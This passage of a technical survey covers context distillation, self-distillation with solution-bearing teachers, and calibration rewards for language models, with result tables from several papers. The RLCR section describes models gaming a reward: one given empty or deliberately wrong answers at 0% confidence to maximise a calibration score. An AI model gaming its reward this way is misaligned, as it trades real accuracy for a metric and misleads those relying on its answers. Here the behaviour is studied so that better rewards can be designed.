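Forward KL favours the student that produces muddled output 40% of the time, because it covers both methods, while reverse KL favours the student that does one method well. Ye and colleagues use reverse KL because a student often can't reproduce everything a prompted teacher does.

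### Training on the student's own answers

Their method, on-policy context distillation, also changes who writes the text. The student receives the bare question and writes a response. The teacher then reads the prompt, the question and the student's response, and computes at every position what it would have written next. Training reduces

loss = average over the tokens of the student's response of KL(student's next token ‖ teacher's next token)

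where both sets of probabilities depend on the question and the response so far, but only the teacher's depend on the prompt. The loss is then averaged over many questions.

A student trained only on the teacher's careful responses never practises recovering from its own bad start. If it later opens with "Same price", it has had no training on what should come next. On-policy training gives it that practice, because the student writes the responses it is trained on. After a hasty opening, a teacher prompted to check its work might give a high probability to a correction, and the student would learn to write one.

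Unlike GRPO, the method gives the student a target at every token and needs no answer key, so a developer could in principle use it to teach careful habits in essays or medical advice. But the student will also learn the teacher's mistakes, because the target is whatever the prompted model would have written.

On-policy training beat the older method in ten of Ye and colleagues' eleven main comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.3 points. The older method differed in two ways, training on the teacher's responses and using forward KL, so the comparisons don't show which difference mattered. The on-policy student also forgot less. After training with a prompt about classifying harmful content, a small Qwen model trained on-policy kept its accuracy on medical questions and finished about four points above one trained the older way.

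The student learned better when the teacher's weights stayed fixed. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, it solved 53.9% of the games with a fixed teacher and 18.8% when teacher and student shared the same changing weights.

The experiment closest to careful reasoning used mathematics. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attempt 30 problems, without showing it the correct answers, and write a general lesson from each attempt. They put these lessons in the teacher's prompt. On 1,000 new problems, the model scored 75.0% with no lessons, 79.0% with the best set of lessons in its prompt, and 80.9% after training, with no lessons in the prompt. However, they chose the best set using problems with known answers. With sets chosen at random, the model scored 77.6% with the lessons in the prompt and 79.7% after training.

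Small models have trouble with long guidance. When smaller Qwen models received the 8-billion-parameter model's lessons in their own prompts, their accuracy sometimes fell. They improved when only the larger model saw the lessons and they learned from it. This gives some support to the idea that a trained routine interferes less than a long instruction, though a small model may gain from a stronger teacher whatever the teacher's prompt contains.

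### What a share above 1 means

On medical exam questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.4% without the prompt, 66.4% with it and 76.3% after training. Training therefore raised the score by about 2.4 times as much as the prompt did (16.9 points versus 7.0). A perfect copy of the teacher would score 66.4%, so the extra 9.9 points must come from something other than copying.

Some of them probably come from practice on similar questions, as with the larger Llama model earlier. Over 50 training steps, the student wrote 6,400 responses in the style of the exam. Training didn't use the right answers, but the student could still learn to finish within the length limit and state its choice clearly. Reverse KL may have helped too, because a student that concentrates on its teacher's most likely tokens may avoid some of the teacher's mistakes.

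Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, repeated the medical experiment with Ye and colleagues' code and data, but used a prompt optimised for each model. The shares in the table are calculated from the scores in the two papers.

| Model | Experiment | Bare | With prompt | After training | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ye and colleagues | 59.4% | 66.4% | 76.3% | 2.4 |
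| Llama-3.2-3B | Wang and colleagues | 60.0% | 73.2% | 74.8% | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ye and colleagues | 68.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wang and colleagues | 65.8% | 79.2% | 77.1% | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ye and colleagues | 46.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wang and colleagues | 51.4% | 61.4% | 58.9% | 0.8 |

The better prompts raised the teachers' scores by 7 to 9 points, but the students' final scores were about the same as before or slightly lower. If training mainly transferred what was in the prompt, a much better prompt should have produced a better student. Much of the improvement on this test seems to have come from practice with the questions, and the ratio of 2.4 seems to be largely due to a weak prompt. The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues trained for twice as many steps and averaged the last three measurements.

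Qwen3-8B scored 71.2% without the prompt, 71.4% with it and 69.3% after training. The prompt's gain was so small that the share of it reproduced by training, −9.5, is meaningless.

The prompt made a much larger difference on Sokoban, where Ye and colleagues left some of the rules out of the game's description. It raised the win rate from 9.4% to 48.4%, and training raised it to 53.9%, about 1.1 times the prompt's gain. But that prompt supplied facts about the game. None of these scores shows whether a student learned a way of working. Researchers would have to read the student's responses and count, for example, how often it checks a step and how often the check catches a mistake.

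### Prompts that are hard to copy

A prompt full of specific details is harder to train into a model's weights than a short instruction. *Generative Prompt Internalization* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts of 474 to 1,424 tokens that listed the commands an agent could use to operate a computer, browse the web or shop online. A Llama model trained to imitate the prompted responses kept 92%, 71% and 66% of the prompted score on the three tasks. These are shares of the whole score, not of the gain from the prompt, so they aren't comparable with the shares above.

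The team then added a second exercise, in which the student had to write out the missing prompt and explain why its own response should change to match the teacher's. The figures rose to 100%, 82% and 82%. The tests were small (web-browsing successes rose from 12 in 100 to 14), but the exercise is relevant to careful reasoning because it trains the model on the reason for a behaviour as well as on examples of it.

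Using several prompts at once creates another problem, because the student learns a blend of the prompted teachers. *Flux-OPD* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) proves that when the teacher's prompt varies, reverse KL pulls the student towards the geometric mean of the prompted teachers' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, while forward KL pulls it towards their ordinary average. Suppose one prompt is "be brief" and another is "check everything". The table shows what each teacher would write next and what the student would learn.

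| Next move | "Be brief" teacher | "Check everything" teacher | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the answer | 80% | 1% | 40.5% | 24% |
| Check the last step | 1% | 80% | 40.5% | 24% |
| Restate the question | 19% | 19% | 19% | 52% |

Under reverse KL, the student mostly restates the question, which neither prompt makes especially likely but both allow. A developer who wants to copy a long list of instructions about reasoning would do better to put them all in one prompt and check how the teacher responds. The developer could also test whether students learn more from the teacher with the prompt than without it. In the same team's experiments on writing prompts for video generators, students of a prompted teacher did slightly worse than students of the unprompted one on three of four average scores.

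### Reasoning from rules that are no longer there

Snell and colleagues' student models often answered without reasoning first. A developer who wants a model to reason without being prompted has to keep the reasoning in the training examples and remove only the text that prompted it.

In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which trains a model to apply written safety rules without having them in the prompt. A reasoning model first receives a request together with the relevant rules and reasons about how they apply. Another model with access to the rules scores the responses. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the relevant rule and apply it. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, again with a judge that has the rules. It reported that its models became harder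 to trick into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. Developers could presumably use the same method to teach careful reasoning, with rules such as "before you agree with the user, check the claim", as long as a judge could tell whether a response had followed them.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *P²O*, combine the idea with GRPO to deal with problems that a model almost always fails, from which GRPO learns little or nothing. A problem counts as hard if at most one of six attempts succeeds. For these problems, a search procedure rewrites the instructions again and again in the light of failed attempts, until some version helps. In the next round, the model attempts the hard problems with the new instructions in its prompt. Training then adjusts the weights in proportion to

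advantage × gradient of log P(response | question alone)

As in STaR's objective, only the question appears after the bar, so training makes the successful solution more likely when the instructions are absent.

To measure what this step contributes, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems with and without it, then averaged the model's accuracy over six mathematics tests. The model scored 65.2% with the step. When training left the instructions in front of the question, it scored 55.6%, below the 60.5% of ordinary GRPO, apparently because it had learned to solve the problems only with the instructions, which were absent during testing.

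Ordinary GRPO's results give an idea of how noisy these scores are. On the same problems it scored 60.5% with six attempts per problem, 56.4% with eight and 57.0% with twelve. More attempts shouldn't make training worse, so differences of three or four points between runs may mean little. The ablation's gap of almost ten points is more convincing.

Some words in a response, such as "following the hint above", make sense only next to the prompt that produced them. Lu and colleagues therefore added a filter that drops any token whose probability falls to less than a hundredth of its original value, or rises more than tenfold, when the instructions are removed. The filter raised scores by an average of 1.5 points across eight comparisons. In all four direct comparisons using the 4-billion-parameter model, instructions that the model wrote for itself produced better students than instructions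 from a much stronger model, although three of the gaps were about a point or less. This fits the other evidence on guidance from stronger models.

### When the prompt comes back

A student who has memorised a textbook shouldn't do worse when allowed to open it. Wang and colleagues, the team that repeated the medical experiment, found that language models often do. They trained students in 14 configurations, each a combination of models and task, and then put the training prompt back. In eight of the 14, the prompt lowered accuracy and overturned many answers that had been right without it. They call the second effect harm:

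harm = share of questions answered wrongly with the prompt, among those answered correctly without it

In other configurations the prompt still helped, which suggests that the student had not fully absorbed it, or made little difference either way.

A likely reason is that the training loss applies only to the student without the prompt. Nothing controls what the prompt does to the student after its weights have changed. Wang and colleagues' remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a term that does:

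loss = distillation loss + β × KL(student without the prompt ‖ student with the prompt)

During each update, training holds the unprompted probabilities in this term fixed, so the term changes only the prompted behaviour. The weight β was 0.5 in most runs. Consistency training uses the same idea to counter biasing cues. The table shows results for five configurations, with win rates instead of accuracy for the two games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid while avoiding holes.

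| Student and task | Standard: bare | Standard: prompt returned | Standard: harm | Anchored: bare | Anchored: prompt returned | Anchored: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Sokoban | 51.0% | 32.8% | 35.7% | 52.6% | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 63.8% | 52.6% | 41.2% | 69.5% | 65.4% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 58.9% | 63.8% | 11.8% | 62.5% | 61.8% | 7.6% |
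| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 73.4% | 86.5% | 5.6% | 74.5% | 70.1% | 13.3% |

Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. It usually did not reduce performance on bare questions. The clearest exception is in the last row, where the prompt still added 13 points after standard training. Anchoring the prompted behaviour to the weaker unprompted behaviour removed that gain.

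The harm figures for the games are probably too high. The models played each game once in each condition, with random sampling, so some wins would have become losses on a second try even without the prompt. The medical figures don't have this problem, because the models always chose the most likely token at each step. Each configuration also had only one training run.

The added term should work because reducing it limits how much the prompt can change accuracy. Over whole responses, the prompt can change the average probability of a correct answer by at most √(KL ÷ 2), where KL is the average divergence in the added term. If training reduces KL to 0.02, the average change can't exceed 10 percentage points. A more obvious remedy, training the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt, did worse in the one configuration where the team tried it. Accuracy with the prompt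 fell to about 66% early in training, then slowly recovered.

This matters for careful reasoning because users and companies keep adding old instructions to models that no longer need them. Guo and colleagues noted a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, which did worse when given worked examples, although its training was very different. Wang and colleagues tested only the effect of adding back the exact prompt used in training, so we don't know whether a loosely similar instruction, such as a user's own "think carefully", would also hurt performance.

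### A teacher that has seen the solution

The prompts so far told the teacher how to work, but a developer can also show it the correct solution, hoping the student will learn to reason towards it. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the reasoning in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They took 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output could solve only some of the time, and varied how much help the prompt gave. They also counted how often the model used ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

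| In the prompt | Accuracy | Average tokens | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its chain of thought | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its chain of thought | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model could see the full solution, it wrote short reasoning that expressed hardly any doubt. The team then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses of this kind, and separately on 800 correct responses it had written without help.

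| Test | Before | After training on unaided responses | After training on solution-guided responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Every response in both sets reached the right answer, so a filter that checks only answers would have passed them all. Kim and colleagues conclude that the guided responses taught the model a confident style that works only when the solution is already known. The unaided responses were also about six times as long, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing expressions of doubt from that of losing the other content in those extra 10,000 tokens.

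Training on the student's own answers didn't solve the problem. On-policy training lowered the same model's AIME 2024 score by about 40% when the teacher's prompt contained the full solution, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the chain of thought from the solution made the drop smaller, but the model still scored lower than before training. Updating the teacher along with the student made the problem worse, because a more confident student produced a more confident teacher, which then trained the student to be even more confident.

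To test whether the missing doubt itself lowered accuracy, the team penalised doubt words during GRPO. In the earlier example with two correct responses out of eight, every token of a correct response would normally get an advantage of +1.73. Under the penalty, a "wait" in that response gets −0.5 instead, so training makes the word less likely even when the solution is correct. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with the solution-guided teacher. Suppressing these words can therefore do harm, but the harm may not come from the loss of doubt itself, because a model discouraged from writing "check" or "alternatively" may also do less checking and try fewer alternatives.

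Confident reasoning sometimes works better. On a chemistry dataset with six types of problem, earlier researchers found that a teacher with privileged information made responses much shorter and more accurate than GRPO did. Kim and colleagues think this works when test questions closely resemble training questions, because a model that has practised a procedure many times has little need to check it. They found the same pattern when they varied the number of training problems. With up to 128 mathematics problems, the solution-guided method quickly reached high scores on those problems with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. General assistants constantly get unfamiliar questions, and on unfamiliar competition problems the method did worse than the untrained model with every size of training set, especially the smallest.

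### Copying a manner and copying an answer

Kim and colleagues measure the help in a prompt by how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct response:

information in the prompt = uncertainty given the question − uncertainty given the question and the prompt

An instruction such as "check each step" is the same for every question, so by this measure it contains no information about any particular answer and changes only how the model works. A student can in principle match a teacher with such a prompt exactly, because the teacher's behaviour depends only on the question, which the student also sees. If the teacher is instead given a worked solution, which is different for every question, the student can't see it. The student can copy the teacher's tone but can't reproduce the steps that depend on the solution.

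This distinction helps explain why Ye and colleagues' general lessons improved performance in mathematics while Kim and colleagues' solutions damaged it. It also raises a concern about how STaR repairs failed attempts. But STaR shows the model only the answer, and the table above suggests that partial help removes much less of the model's doubt than a full chain of thought does.

A prompt that only describes how to reason can still teach a model to reason badly. In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) told five models to proceed directly without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its correct responses. This context distillation lowered all five models' scores on AIME 2024. The 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier experiment fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, and a 32-billion-parameter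 model fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, a loss of 11 problems out of 30. The three ordinary models lost only two to four problems each. The prompt contained no solution this time, so the damage came from the manner alone, though the responses were probably shorter as well.

The companion paper also tests the effect of adding doubt. The team cut off failed solutions by two base models partway through, added a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the failures then ended in the right answer. Some would have recovered anyway with a second try, but when the team made the cut 90% of the way through, continuing without the added sentence rescued almost none. The sentence didn't say what was wrong, so the models must have been able to find some of their own errors when prompted to look.

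However, most spontaneous doubt is misplaced. When reasoning models questioned a step with no visible error, GPT-5 judged that they were on a wrong path only 24% of the time on average. Copying more doubt into a model is therefore a poor goal in itself. A developer wants the student to keep the doubts that catch errors, but filtering for correct answers or counting uses of "wait" doesn't identify them.

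Training models to express doubt also helped some and harmed others. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models on LIMO, a public set of 800 solutions by strong reasoning models in which "wait" appears 77 times per response on average. Three Qwen models improved on AIME 2024, one of them to 2.6 times its earlier score, while other models with similar starting scores got much worse. Before training, the models that improved were already reasonably likely to write words such as "wait" where the solutions used them. The other models were very unlikely to. On-policy training might suit those models better, since it starts from what the student writes and changes it gradually, but the team didn't compare it with fine-tuning on this data.

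## Calibration: training a model to know how sure it is

A model can learn to write "wait" and "maybe" without learning when doubt is justified. A more direct way to teach it when to doubt is to compare its confidence in each answer with whether the answer was right.

Researchers measure that confidence in different ways, and some findings that seem to conflict come from different measures. On a multiple-choice question, they can take the probability that the model gives to "B" as the next token. On an open question, they can ask the model many times. If 35 of 50 answers to the coat question say "cheaper", however they word it, the model's confidence in "cheaper" is 70%. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which may differ from the other two measures.

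### Before and after post-training

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that their base models' next-token probabilities were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But a model trained further on human preferences looked very miscalibrated. This didn't surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probabilities on whatever earns the most reward.

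Raising the model's temperature largely repaired the damage on several tests. This simple adjustment flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order. If a model gives two options 99% and 1%, a temperature of 2.5 turns these into about 86% and 14%. Since this helped so much, the model had probably kept most of its information about which answers were doubtful, and training had mainly inflated its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

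OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described the same pattern, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that post-training can harm calibration even while it improves accuracy.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to open questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments on four families of models, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. After post-training, many models were overconfident.

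Calibration seems to depend on the kind of post-training. The team compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the loss that each kind of training minimises. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use log loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions and gets 60% of them right. If each question counts as simply right or wrong, its average log loss is about 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce that to 0.673. Minimising log loss therefore tends to correct the overconfidence. Training on rewards or preferences lacks this incentive, because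 a model can score well while being overconfident.

They proved that a model is calibrated in their sense exactly when no simple correction of this kind would lower its loss. The claim that pretraining finds such corrections is a plausible but unproven assumption, and it holds only if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up at each answer.

A chain of thought breaks that condition, because a model that needs to work out a problem can't predict the result beforehand. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems before answering. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual samples disagreed with it. Reasoning can therefore disturb this form of calibration even without reinforcement learning.

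Two later papers complicate these findings. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could choose at random according to stated probabilities. In the OLMo-2 family, errors grew at every stage of post-training, while trillions more tokens of ordinary pretraining did not make a Qwen model worse. Instruction tuning also worsened the failure in a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, so that stage may cause harm too. However, choosing at random is a different skill from judging one's own answers.

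*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines whether the chat format contributes to overconfidence in instruction-tuned models, since earlier researchers had tested these models only in that format. There is some reason to think it does, because *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

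### Why a reward for correct answers favours guessing

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p for answering and 0 for saying "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has the higher expected reward.

Most public tests give a model no credit for expressing uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave any, and the credit was minimal. A developer who wants to rank high on these leaderboards therefore has a reason to train a model that guesses.

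One remedy is to give partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. This teaches the model to judge whether its confidence is above 50%, but gives it no reason to distinguish 55% from 95%.

### A penalty for misplaced confidence

Damani and colleagues presented a finer-grained reward at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

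reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². A model that claims certainty gets 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any Brier score. Subtracting this from p gives

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

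The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most, p², by stating its confidence honestly. If p is 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36, stating 90% earns 0.27 and stating 100% earns 0.20.

Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would not encourage this, since a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. When Damani and colleagues tried such a reward, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

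Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but combining it with the correctness reward can fail in the same way. An honest model's expected reward is then p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). The table compares expected rewards for an honest model.

| Chance of being right | Correctness alone | RLCR | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
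| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the log loss on the stated confidence, a model earns 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported at 50% confidence, earns about −0.19 on average. The model therefore earns more by giving its best answer only when it is more than about 65% sure, and by answering wrong on purpose otherwise.

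In general, the correctness reward must be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one at the same stated confidence, q. For squared error, this difference is (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For log loss, it is log((1 − q) ÷ q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no fixed reward is large enough.

Damani and colleagues confirmed the failure with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer. When trained with squared error, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. When trained with log loss, it almost always gave the invalid answer with 0% confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but made no correct predictions. A model trained with log loss on HotpotQA didn't fail this way,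 and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for squared error. Whether the failure occurs seems to depend on how often the model is very unsure.

RLCR could slow learning on hard problems, where the model is weakest, because it rewards improvement there less. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Either improvement would add 0.10 if the reward depended only on correctness. However, the main experiments show little loss of accuracy.

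### What the reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. They had removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence figure. They then tested it on questions with both relevant paragraphs present and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

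The table includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC guards against a known flaw in expected calibration error, which is that a model can score well by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
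|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tasks, it roughly halved the base model's calibration error. The gain in AUROC matters as much, because it means the model learned to give lower confidence to the answers more likely to be wrong instead of just lowering its confidence in every answer. Its confidence varied widely, while the model trained only on correctness gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%.

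An error of 0.21 is still large. It means the model's stated confidence on unfamiliar tasks was typically about 20 points from its actual accuracy. When the team sampled several answers to the same question, the model could also give high confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

The comparison favours RLCR somewhat, because the correctness-only model was never trained to state its confidence. The team got a confidence figure from it by appending a sentence about confidence to its response. The separate classifier is a fairer comparison, since the team trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the first one's answers. It came close to RLCR on calibration error but was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar tasks, and it requires running two models.

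In Damani and colleagues' experiments, training also improved calibration far more than prompting did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its doubts lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis, and its responses were then hardly longer than the ordinary model's, at 113 tokens against 92.

The results varied between models:

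| Model trained on HotpotQA questions | Unfamiliar tasks: before | Reward for correctness | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

RLCR lowered the calibration error of all three models. But ordinary training clearly raised it only in Qwen2.5-7B, so most of the evidence that a reward for correctness damages calibration on new tasks comes from that model. The other two were already overconfident, and ordinary training did not fix that.

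A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR, compared with 0.26 with ordinary training, and accuracy was almost the same. But the analyses of doubt were generic and rarely mentioned particular steps. To improve them, the team fine-tuned the base model before RLCR on 500 of its own solutions, paired with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This warm-up gave the best calibration, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without it and 52.5% for ordinary training.

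When the team read the model's responses, they found that it often reached the right answer and then entered an unrelated number in the answer space, as if every question were about mathematics. They had first suspected that the model had lost knowledge. Instructing it in the prompt not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the model entering its answers incorrectly, which training had made the default but a prompt could suppress.

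### Better confidence and worse abstention

Reasoning models seem to state their confidence better than ordinary ones. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models built on the same base, on six sets of questions. They told each model to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and then to choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The count may be slightly off, as the paper's tables give two of the reasoning models identical figures throughout.)

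On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a reasoning version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output had almost the same accuracy, 71.8% and 72.7%, but their calibration errors were 0.129 and 0.042. Better knowledge can't explain much of that difference. The ordinary model gave over 80% of its answers a confidence of around 85% or 95%. The reasoning model used a wider range of confidence levels, though it rarely went below 55%.

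Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to the way these models reason. Confidence became more accurate as the chain of thought went on, and removing habits such as considering alternatives and backtracking made calibration much worse. Ordinary models also improved when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way. Asking a model to reason explicitly about its confidence helped only a little.

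This is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that a chain of thought harms calibration, because they measured agreement between separate samples. A model that has just worked through a problem can use evidence from that attempt, such as a failed check or a rejected alternative, when it states its confidence. This is also compatible with the finding that rewarding only correctness harms calibration. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones, which post-training may already have made overconfident, so a reasoning model could be better calibrated than those models and still worse calibrated than its own base model.

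*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with the earlier results. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with questions that have no known answer, lack necessary information, rest on a false premise or depend on outdated facts. Training in reasoning made models worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average. This happened even in mathematics and science, where developers train reasoning most. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

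Both findings can be true because stating a confidence and declining to answer are different behaviours. A model could be given 100 questions, half of them unanswerable, and answer them all. If it states 90% confidence on each answerable question and gets 45 of those 50 right, and states 0% on the rest, it is perfectly calibrated, yet it has declined none of the unanswerable questions. Yoon and colleagues' prompt required an answer and a confidence every time, so their test couldn't detect this failure.

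The questions differ too. Theirs came from standard tests with known answers, where the model has to judge whether its answer is correct. If the coat question leaves out the size of the price cut, the model has to recognize that it can't calculate an answer. A reasoning model may instead assume another 20%, do the arithmetic correctly and be confident in the result.

Training gives a model little reason to abstain. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers normally use problems that have an answer, and abstaining never earns a reward. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. That fits the earlier evidence that models don't use their stated confidence to decide when to abstain.

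If a model's confidence is accurate, a program can use it to decide when to abstain. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3 and abstaining scores 0. If the model's confidence is p, the expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75%, so the program could withhold every answer with confidence below 75%. It can use different thresholds for a hospital and a quiz. But this doesn't make the model more cautious by default, because the program decides when to abstain.

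### Training methods from 2026

Later methods differ in what the model learns to produce and when. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, changed STaR, which discards the model's wrong solutions. Their method also uses the failures:

1. The model attempts each problem several times.
2. Correct solutions become examples of how to reason, as in STaR.
3. Every solution, right or wrong, also becomes an example for a second task, in which the model answers yes or no to the question of whether the solution is correct.
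4. The team fine-tunes the model on both kinds of example and repeats the process, for three rounds in all.

They measure confidence as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This fine-tuning uses log loss but avoids the perverse incentive described above. The solution is already fixed when the model judges it, so the model can't improve its score by answering badly.

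| Model, tested on competition mathematics | Calibration error before | After STaR | After EPICAR | AUROC, before → after EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.56 → 0.57 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.41 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.68 → 0.84 |
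| Qwen3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.73 → 0.80 |

Llama-3-3B had the largest drop in calibration error, but it probably just became less confident about everything, since it solved under 9% of the problems and barely improved at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. The Qwen results are more encouraging. Even Qwen3-1.7B, whose calibration error nearly tripled, became much better at ranking its answers, and a temperature adjustment then cut the error to 0.079. After EPICAR, accuracy rose slightly in five models and did not change in Llama-3-1B.

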